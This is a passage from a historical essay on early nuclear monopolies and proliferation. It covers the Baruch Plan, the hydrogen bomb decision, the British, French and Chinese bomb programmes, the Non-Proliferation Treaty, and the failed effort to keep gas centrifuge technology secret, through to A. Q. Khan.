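| **Early steps** | Disclosure of scientific information, then control of ore | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| **End of the American arsenal** | In a late stage, with no date | In a late stage, with no date | Within three months |
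| **Penalties** | None specified | Punishment without a veto | Left to each country's own laws |

The main obstacle was the order in which the two sides would give up their advantages. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes a complaint by Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to proceed. Gromyko's proposed order was just as one-sided, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

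Inspection would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers, which is the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Americans also had reason to hide how few bombs they owned.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, so he could not easily drop it. At the end of December 1946 the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

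### Whether a better offer would have worked

Those who think a chance for international control was missed can point to American inflexibility. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, records that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes Baruch as confident that America could get its way by insisting, because it alone had the bomb.

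The Soviet position also moved a little. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal by Molotov for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Cables between Stalin and Molotov, examined in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that both men followed the talks closely.

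Soviet leaders may not have wanted an agreement. Molotov proposed placing the inspectors within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union could block them. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb had been running for ten months when Baruch presented his plan, and nothing suggests that Stalin considered stopping it. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

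Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. They think control might have had a chance if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equally strong, but they admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Their reading is the more convincing one. A fairer American plan would probably have failed too, although no one can be sure, since the United States never offered one.

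Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. So Stalin may have wanted a bomb regardless of what the Americans did, or he may have wanted one because he was sure they would keep theirs. The first motive would make this a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second a failure of trust, but Stalin would have acted the same way in both cases.

### Four years of monopoly

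The United States made surprisingly little use of its nuclear monopoly. According to the Department of Energy (1993), it had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It also had trouble assembling the bombs and getting them to their targets.

American officials expected the bomb to give them power in negotiations, and some called it "the winning weapon". Byrnes shared this hope at first, but by the end of 1945 he had found that the bomb did not help him with the Soviets, and he turned to international control. In 1948 a communist coup in Czechoslovakia installed a government obedient to Moscow, and Soviet forces blockaded the land routes to West Berlin. The bomb did not prevent either move, though it may have deterred something worse.

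A more drastic use of the monopoly would have been to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Several American generals favoured this, including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, although at times a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war.

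Truman's government never adopted the idea. The public was tired of war, and the armed forces had shrunk too far to defeat the Soviet Union. In a war, Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. The air force had too few bombs, and it did not know where to drop them because American intelligence had found few of the Soviet atomic plants.

The case for a preventive strike was also weakened by forecasts that the US monopoly would last for years. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so confident that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for the system, which was ready only just in time to detect the 1949 explosion. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that better intelligence on Soviet progress could have made a preventive strike more likely. Public support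 for a strike grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union could already retaliate.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led American officials to reconsider a weapon that physicists had discussed since the war. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than fission alone. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated in a memorandum, printed in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that one such bomb could destroy 100 square miles or more.

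The commission asked its scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, for an opinion, and at the end of October 1949 they recommended against developing the weapon. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes the majority's objection that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. The majority hoped that American restraint would set an example. They thought that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

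Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, went further and suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected instruments outside a country would probably detect a test. Monitoring from outside would have avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, though it could not have revealed research before a test.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) also told the commission that it was not satisfied with the scale of fissile material production for bombs, so it was not asking the United States to stop arming.

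Advocates of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union had surprised the United States once and might already be ahead. Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. Fuchs confessed in the same month, too late to influence the decision. He had attended discussions of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, so advocates then used his confession to argue for faster work.

The United States and the Soviet Union both began with a hydrogen bomb design that did not work. The American "Classical Super", which Soviet physicists called the "tube", was meant to ignite a long column of fusion fuel at one end. American calculations in 1950 showed that every important point of the programme had been wrong. In the spring of 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better method, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The United States tested a device using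 this method, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake", which wrapped layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. Soviet physicists gave up on the tube design and arrived at their own version of the two-stage Teller–Ulam method early in 1954. That March the Americans tested Bravo, a bomb far more powerful than the layer cake. The Soviets tested their two-stage bomb in November 1955.

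If the Soviet "layer cake" design counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States. It took three years to match the more powerful two-stage design, a year less than it had taken to match the fission bomb.

### What Fuchs gave away, and whether restraint would have been matched

American physicists argued over how much Fuchs had helped the Soviet Union. In May 1952 Hans Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean that the early ideas Fuchs knew were so mistaken that they would have led Soviet scientists to the same failure. Teller feared that Fuchs had passed on the principle of radiation implosion, in which radiation compresses the fuel. Physicists had discussed it in his presence in 1946.

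Each was partly right. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* summarises research by German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who used documents from the Russian presidential archive. Fuchs had described radiation implosion to the Soviets, although he later denied this to the FBI. But they did not see its use, and neither did Teller or Ulam before 1951. Soviet designers also learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. The Soviet Union still caught up faster than it had with the fission bomb, even though this time it had no working design to copy.

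American research started the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme, since reports from spies first drew Soviet scientists to the subject. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994, in an essay hostile to Teller, that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb because it heard about his. This explains how Soviet interest began, but doesn't explain enough of what followed. Soviet physicists were working on the problem in the late 1940s, before Truman's decision, and Goncharov judged that by 1950 they had as many ideas as the Americans. Truman's announcement and the Mike and Bravo tests each made the work more urgent.

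If the United States had held back, the Soviet programme would probably have continued more slowly, and the Americans might still have lost little by waiting. At the time of the Soviet layer-cake test in 1953, they had more than a thousand atomic warheads against roughly 120 Soviet ones, and the Soviet two-stage bomb was more than two years away. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged with hindsight that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. Truman could not have known this, because the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb before the 1953 test, and its last forecast of a Soviet weapon had been wrong by years.

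### How the arsenals grew

The American figures below are official, and the later ones come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. That table's figure for the American stockpile in 1955 is about a quarter above the official number, so its Soviet estimates may be just as inaccurate.

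| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) | American warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 8 |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Once hydrogen bombs entered production, its explosive power grew even faster than the number of warheads. Between 1953 and 1955, the number of warheads roughly doubled, while their total yield rose about fortyfold, from 73 to 2,880 megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

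The end of the monopoly explains why the United States wanted a larger arsenal, but not why it wanted one so large. From 1955 to 1962, it added about seven warheads for every one the Soviet Union added. It could have stopped much earlier if it had been trying only to offset Soviet warheads.

American planners doubted that Western troops could stop the Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions after demobilisation. The United States therefore built large numbers of shorter-range nuclear weapons for use in Europe and other theatres of war. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, also preferred nuclear weapons because they cost less than a large army.

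The American armed services also competed for nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s the air force had bombers and land-based missiles, the navy had missile submarines and carrier aircraft, and the army had atomic artillery. A nuclear role brought money and influence, which gave each service reason to want more weapons. Their separate war plans often covered the same targets, and the government began to merge them only in 1960.

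American politicians had little to gain by asking whether the country had enough weapons. In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted a far larger Soviet bomber fleet than the Soviet Union built. A mistaken belief in a missile gap followed, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Both errors began with fear of the Soviet Union, and Soviet secrecy made them hard to correct, so they were at least partly connected to the arms race.

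The false gaps cannot fully explain the growth of the American stockpile either. It had already passed 5,500 warheads in 1957, when the first Soviet satellite set off the missile scare. It grew by 5,700 between 1962 and 1967, after American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead.

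## Britain, France and China: partners refused the bomb

American and Soviet leaders kept the bomb from their allies. Britain and France, both American allies, built their own bombs and first tested them in 1952 and 1960. China, a Soviet ally, followed in 1964, after the Soviet Union had promised help and then withdrawn it. Sweden and West Germany could also have built bombs but decided against it.

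### Britain

In 1940 Britain's atomic project was ahead of the American one. The following year British officials turned down closer cooperation, supposedly because they doubted American security, although Soviet spies were already inside the British project. In July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". The two projects merged in August 1943, with Britain as the junior partner, and British scientists went to Los Alamos, including the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

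At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the partnership after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later, and the agreement did not bind his successor. American officials could not find their copy, which turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone did not recognise the British code name, Tube Alloys, and thought the document was about naval guns. In April 1946 Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he felt no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant.

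The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, prohibited sharing atomic secrets with any other country. While Congress was debating it, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, and the case helped the bill's supporters. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before.

The British programme began before the Act. Attlee set up a secret committee on the bomb four days after Hiroshima, and in December 1945 the committee approved a plant to make plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. Attlee and a few ministers formally decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947, a week after the Act took effect.

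Ministers also cared about Britain's standing. In October 1946 they were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant as too expensive when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. He complained about how Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had just talked to him, and insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it". Attlee later explained the decision differently, saying that NATO did not yet exist and he feared the Americans might withdraw from Europe. The historian Margaret Gowing called the decision "almost instinctive" and did not think it was a response to any immediate military threat. Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb even with American help, which would have made the bomb quicker and cheaper to build.

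Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. William Penney, who led the design, and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos, so they had the tacit knowledge that Soviet designers lacked. But Britain had no plutonium of its own until its production reactors started up, the first in October 1950. It built them during a fuel shortage so severe that factories had stopped work in early 1947 because they had no coal.

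The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen device a month after Britain's first atomic test. Britain began work on a hydrogen bomb in 1954 and tested one successfully in November 1957. In 1958 the two governments agreed to resume sharing weapon designs and materials. By then secrecy could no longer keep Britain from having atomic or hydrogen bombs, and the first Soviet satellite had made American leaders more interested in their allies' science.

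### France

French physicists had helped lead chain-reaction research before the war, and several worked in the wartime laboratory in Montreal. France set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945 without American help. In December 1954 its prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, let secret preparatory work on a bomb go ahead.

In the autumn of 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on both countries, while the United States used financial pressure to make Britain stop. Many French leaders concluded that they could not count on American protection. The French bomb programme, which was already almost two years old, gained money and political support and moved faster. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960.

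The American law that let the United States share nuclear weapons information with Britain in 1958 covered only allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which ruled out France. President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint command in 1966. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant think France's bomb encouraged a partly illusory belief that the country had fully recovered its independence.

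### Soviet aid to China

Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he wanted one. He asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help in October 1954, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States threatened China with nuclear attack. Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that it should spend its money on the economy instead. He offered only a small research reactor. Chinese leaders approved a weapons programme anyway on 15 January 1955. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes the exchange between Mao and Khrushchev using Chinese and Russian records.

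Three countries had the bomb by then, so the American monopoly was over. But China faced a Soviet monopoly within the communist bloc, and Mao did not want to depend on Soviet protection.

Khrushchev became more generous when he needed political support. Rivals tried to remove him in June 1957, Mao took his side, and on 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment to enrich uranium, and uranium gas to start the process. Shen and Xia see the agreement as repayment for Mao's support. Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons to help. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, examines two letters in which Kurchatov and his superiors urged the Soviet leadership to export more nuclear technology. They wanted to match American aid to other countries and to draw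 on their allies' uranium.

The Soviet Union gave China a research reactor, a particle accelerator and machines for gaseous diffusion. It also sent 233 experts to help design and build China's nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering. Soviet bomb designers lectured in China in the summer of 1958. Each could discuss only his own part of the improved Soviet bomb of 1951, and Soviet leaders refused to share anything newer.

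Relations soured that August, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without warning Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. China then delayed handing over an American Sidewinder missile that had landed unexploded on its territory, and the missile finally arrived without the heat sensor that guided it. By then the model bomb was under guard in sealed railway wagons. Soviet officials repeatedly found fault with the storeroom the Chinese had built for it, and on 20 June 1959 they wrote that delivery would have to wait. The last Soviet nuclear experts left China in August 1960.

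Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, blames the break on Mao's willingness to accept a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Shen and Xia point out that Mao had expressed this willingness in Moscow in November 1957 and that aid continued for about a year afterwards. The dates fit Shen and Xia's explanation better, although the shelling may have made Khrushchev take the remark more seriously.

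### How the aid and its withdrawal changed the timetable

When the Soviet experts left, China had completed nine of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, and nine others had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese scientists pieced together shredded Soviet documents, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. They named their own effort Project 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter.

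China gave priority to a uranium bomb because its enrichment plant was closer to completion than its plutonium reactor when Soviet aid ended. Ichikawa quotes the official Chinese history, which describes the enrichment plant at Lanzhou as basically complete at that point. At the reactor site, workers had only dug the pit and poured the concrete base. *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* dates the first weapon-grade output from Lanzhou to 14 January 1964. China tested its first bomb on 16 October that year.

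The Soviet letter of June 1959 allows a rough estimate of the delay. The Soviets thought China was at least two years from producing material for a bomb, so the earliest likely date was mid-1961, about two and a half years before Lanzhou produced it. The true delay was probably shorter, because the Soviet estimate was a minimum and the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward would have slowed the work anyway. Even with the delay, China took just over five years to get the bomb, less than the eight that Premier Zhou Enlai had allowed in July 1959.

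The time that Soviet aid saved is harder to estimate. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed at least 15 years. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this claim and calls the aid a hindrance in the longer run. Shen and Xia believe that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid. A comparison with other countries supports their view. In this table, the Soviet programme starts with the crash programme of August 1945, and the French one with the preparatory work of 1954.

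| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Years after first American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5.2 | 14.6 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 19.3 |

China started at almost the same time as France and took nearly twice as long, despite Soviet help, because it had far less industry and very few nuclear physicists. Without that help, China would have had to design its own reactors and enrichment machines, and probably would not have tested a bomb before the late 1960s. The aid probably saved China more time than it lost when the aid was withdrawn. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal to deliver the model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage.

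American analysts concluded in April 1962 that even a complete halt in Soviet aid would have delayed the Chinese programme without ending it (Office of the Historian, *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities*, 1962). But they badly underestimated the Lanzhou plant. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (Office of the Historian, 1963) put its first weapon-grade uranium no earlier than 1966, and more likely in 1968 or 1969, though analysts could not rule out an earlier test with other material. When air samples showed that the 1964 bomb had used enriched uranium, officials were startled and could not work out where the uranium had come from, according to the National Security Archive.

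China did not then try to match the superpowers. Mao compared such a contest to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Zhao attributes this restraint mainly to poverty. Even a small arsenal was expensive, and the nuclear programme reportedly took more than half of China's military research budget between 1965 and 1979. Zhao also cites American estimates that the arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 by 2025. This build-up began more than half a century after China's first test, so the old nuclear monopolies can hardly explain it.

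### Sweden and West Germany

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers might grow greatly within a decade, but it did not. Stafford and Trager (2022) estimate in *The IAEA Solution* that about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and that only nine have done so.

Sweden began studying the bomb in 1945. It had uranium, reactors and a strong arms industry, and during the 1950s its military leaders asked for nuclear weapons. The government put off the decision for years while research continued. A bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, many Swedes opposed it, and it might have made Sweden, a neutral country, a target. Sweden had no formal protector, though its planners had reason to hope that the West would help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden gave up the option in 1968 by signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

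West Germany had more to fear, with Soviet forces just across its eastern border. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but some of its leaders wanted to keep the option open. In *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Marina Henke traces their ambitions to fear of the Soviet Union, worries about status and alliance politics. According to American Affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions". West Germany signed it in 1969, after winning concessions.

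Scholars disagree about why West Germany agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that a promise of protection may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw it. Alexander Lanoszka's study of American alliances, as summarised by the Dutch think tank HCSS, puts less weight on such threats and more on the reassurance that American troops provided. The two explanations are compatible, because a protector can threaten to withdraw the troops that reassure its ally.

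### The treaty's exchange of technology for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Unlike the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, the treaty leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands.

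Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to explain why sharing technology can keep a rival out of a race when money would fail. Suppose a leader offers to pay a rival every year to stay out. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the rival can no longer catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the rival can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. If the prize for winning is large, though, the bargain works only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

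The weakness of this bargain is that the knowledge that keeps a country close to the leader may also bring it close to building a bomb. Mao accepted "peaceful" Soviet help from 1954 intending to build a weapon. Inspections reduce the danger but bind only countries that have joined the treaty, and India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs outside it. Stafford and Trager think that civilian aid helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons, though they acknowledge that alliance guarantees also limited the number of nuclear-armed countries. Many other signatories had no serious plans for a bomb, so the treaty does not account for all of the roughly 30 capable countries without one.

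### Why some countries built bombs and others stopped

Neither the size of the threat nor the cost explains which countries built a bomb. West Germany was more exposed than Britain or France but did not build one, while China, the poorest of the five countries, went ahead during a famine. Cost mattered more in Sweden, where leaders doubted that they needed the weapon.

Status is a better guide to which countries built the bomb. British, French and Chinese leaders all thought a great power should have it. Swedish leaders did not aspire to great-power status. Some West Germans did, but their country had lost a war, was still divided, and needed its allies' goodwill.

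Countries that doubted their protector moved towards the bomb only if they could risk offending it. French and West German leaders both questioned whether the United States would endanger its own cities for Europe. American troops were holding West Germany's border but not France's, so only France could risk defying Washington.

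## The gas centrifuge and the attempt to keep it secret

China tested its first bomb in 1964 with uranium enriched by gaseous diffusion. By then the Soviet Union had been enriching uranium for seven years with a much smaller machine, the gas centrifuge. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1960 and 1961 to keep their centrifuge work secret, but the United States had published the basic design before it asked its allies to hide theirs. Many countries built centrifuges without help from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist whose theft of Dutch designs in 1975 most accounts blame for the spread of the technology.

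### Small plants that were hard to find

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas at high speed. The heavier atoms move towards the wall, and the lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the middle, much as a dairy machine separates cream from milk. One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links many of them in a series called a cascade. The technology is dual-use because the same kind of plant can make weakly enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium for bombs.

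Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly, which takes huge plants and a lot of power. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a comparison with the centrifuge by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres, and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would have fitted into a school cafeteria and run on a diesel generator.

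A plant that small is easy to hide. In 1961 a chemist at Oak Ridge judged the chances of finding a secret one "very poor", and he was right. Kemp gives two examples in a chapter for Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). American intelligence repeatedly concluded that the Soviet Union had no centrifuge plants. It learned otherwise only when Russia disclosed them after the Soviet collapse, 34 years after the first large one opened. After China's 1964 nuclear test, American analysts were sure that China had no centrifuges, but Chinese engineers were already working on a second generation of them.

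For several years the Soviet Union was the only country with a working centrifuge plant. Nobody else knew, so nobody responded.

### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

The Americans had tried centrifuges first. In 1941 they gave the method nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion and put all the work under one physicist, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. His machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them in 1944. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) reports Kemp's finding that the eventual solutions relied on engineering mostly from around 1900. If so, the United States could have had a working centrifuge during the war, a conclusion Wellerstein calls bold. He points out that the project tried every method but usually gave each to a single laboratory, so no second team was likely to succeed where Beams had failed.

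The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on the gas centrifuge. They started from the unsuccessful American design, and by 1953 a group that included the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe had a reliable machine. American intelligence heard about the work early but had little reason to take it seriously. One returning prisoner told the CIA in 1955 that a colleague had never expected the method to be useful in industry.

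The Soviet government let Zippe and his colleagues go in 1956, and they went home knowing the design. In 1957 Zippe briefed American officials, a West German firm hired two of the former prisoners, and Dutch designers learned the main ideas from one of them in a long talk at a conference. These men had built the centrifuge themselves, so they brought tacit knowledge that the documents collected by Soviet spies in the 1940s had lacked.

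In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe to reproduce the Soviet machine at Beams's university. The commission kept its other centrifuge research secret, but it released Zippe's reports between 1958 and 1960 because officials doubted that the design would prove important and classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient. Over the next two decades, centrifuge programmes began in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. According to Kemp's chapter for Sokolski, almost all of them used the reports as a starting point.

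### The Union Carbide estimates

In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the commission, finished a secret study of who else could build a centrifuge plant for weapons. The company concluded that building a small hidden plant "would not be too difficult". It would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion. The cascade would be the hard part, because as far as the company knew, nobody had yet run even two centrifuges together.

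The study sorted countries into three classes by industry and education. In 1964, the company revised its estimates and also asked how much a country would gain from knowing about American progress. The figures come from the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012).

| Class of country | Examples | Years needed (1960 study) | Years needed without American know-how (1964) | Years needed with it (1964) |
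|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X: highly industrial** | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Y: some industry** | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| **Z: little industry** | Egypt, Cuba | 8, with help from a class X country | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

According to the 1964 figures, keeping American advances secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate country by two. Secrecy could stop only the weakest countries from building a plant at all.

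The estimates grew longer even though the company had meanwhile found the machine itself easy to build. A team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every part and run a cascade within 15 months. A full plant is a larger job than a working model, but the result suggests the 1964 figures were cautious.

### A gentlemen's agreement

American officials had already tried to keep Brazil from getting centrifuges. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. The State Department thought the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities blocked it. West Germany became sovereign the following year, and Brazil later received the centrifuges.

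By 1960 the West German and Dutch programmes were the main concern, because neither was secret and the German one was the most extensive known in the West. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) uses declassified papers to trace the American attempt to have this work kept secret. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted the allies to classify their research and control exports. Arthur Hartman, who worked on European affairs at the State Department, foresaw "terrible problems". He expected that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like a bomb programme, and that German companies would suspect the United States of protecting its own reactor fuel sales. He preferred an international plant or joint European development.

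West German diplomats had the same worry about appearances, because their country had promised not to make nuclear weapons. West Germany also could not legally classify its research if the British or Dutch left theirs open, so all three countries had to act together. American officials toured Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and were surprised to find the Germans willing.

The British accepted the plan but doubted it would work. They thought anyone could already use published information to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make bomb material. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, agreed that the Germans had published a great deal, but noted that they had not released the practical know-how, which he thought secrecy might still protect.

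John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, supported the plan without much confidence in it. He told Herter in June that controls could "hold the line" only "for a while". In the longer run he wanted to sell so much cheap American reactor fuel that other countries would see no point in enriching their own. This might have discouraged companies, but was unlikely to discourage a government that wanted a bomb. In August he told a congressional committee that an advanced country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose to. He said that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", though he still thought it "worth trying".

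By then, news of the talks had leaked to a trade newsletter, infuriating the Germans. The effort to hide the centrifuge made it better known in October, when the story reached the front pages of The New York Times and The Washington Post under headlines about a cheaper way to make atomic bombs. West Germany announced its secrecy rules that month, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The four governments never signed a joint document, and in 1965 the Germans were still resisting American requests to formalise the arrangement.

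Secrecy rules were strict within the United States. By the end of 1966, no more than 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But Zippe's reports had already been published, and by Kemp's count nine countries had successful programmes within a decade.

Several of these countries wanted centrifuges because they disliked depending on the United States or the Soviet Union for reactor fuel. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, which confirmed their fears. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had already agreed by treaty in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, the next year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In these cases a monopoly over fuel supply did push others to act, and most of them responded by building fuel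 plants. Many also liked having the means to make a bomb, though few went on to make one.

### What Khan stole and what he lacked

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the effort more urgent. Pakistan's rival was therefore India, not the four governments keeping centrifuges secret. According to Kemp, Pakistan was already working on centrifuges before Khan came home.

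Khan worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. The designs and supplier information he took in 1975 gave Pakistan what the allies had tried to hide with their 1960 agreement. But the drawings lacked important manufacturing specifications, and they showed an advanced machine that was much harder to make than Zippe's. Pakistani engineers had to make compromises that removed the machine's supposed advantages. Kemp says it performed worse than the simple centrifuges that countries usually built on their own.

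He thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. His view rests partly on statements by the programme's former head and its chief scientist. Like the Soviet physicists in their quarrel with the spies, they may have had reason to stress their own part. Still, Khan's list of suppliers may have been more useful than his drawings. Pakistan used secret purchasing networks to buy dual-use equipment that it could not make, and engineers from Canada and several European countries, especially Germany, helped the programme.

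Union Carbide's 1964 study had put Pakistan in the weakest class, countries that would need foreign advisers, knowledge of the latest designs and imported equipment. Pakistan obtained all three, but Khan's theft supplied only the designs. Pakistan could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb by about 1983, eight years after the theft, compared with the nine years the study had allowed.

The United States and its allies knew about Pakistan's programme early and obstructed its purchases. The National Security Archive describes the effort as half-hearted because Washington had other Cold War priorities.

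### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan then sold the centrifuge technology to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, by Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan also offered it to Iraq and Syria. His customers received the same design that Pakistan had struggled with, often with information missing.

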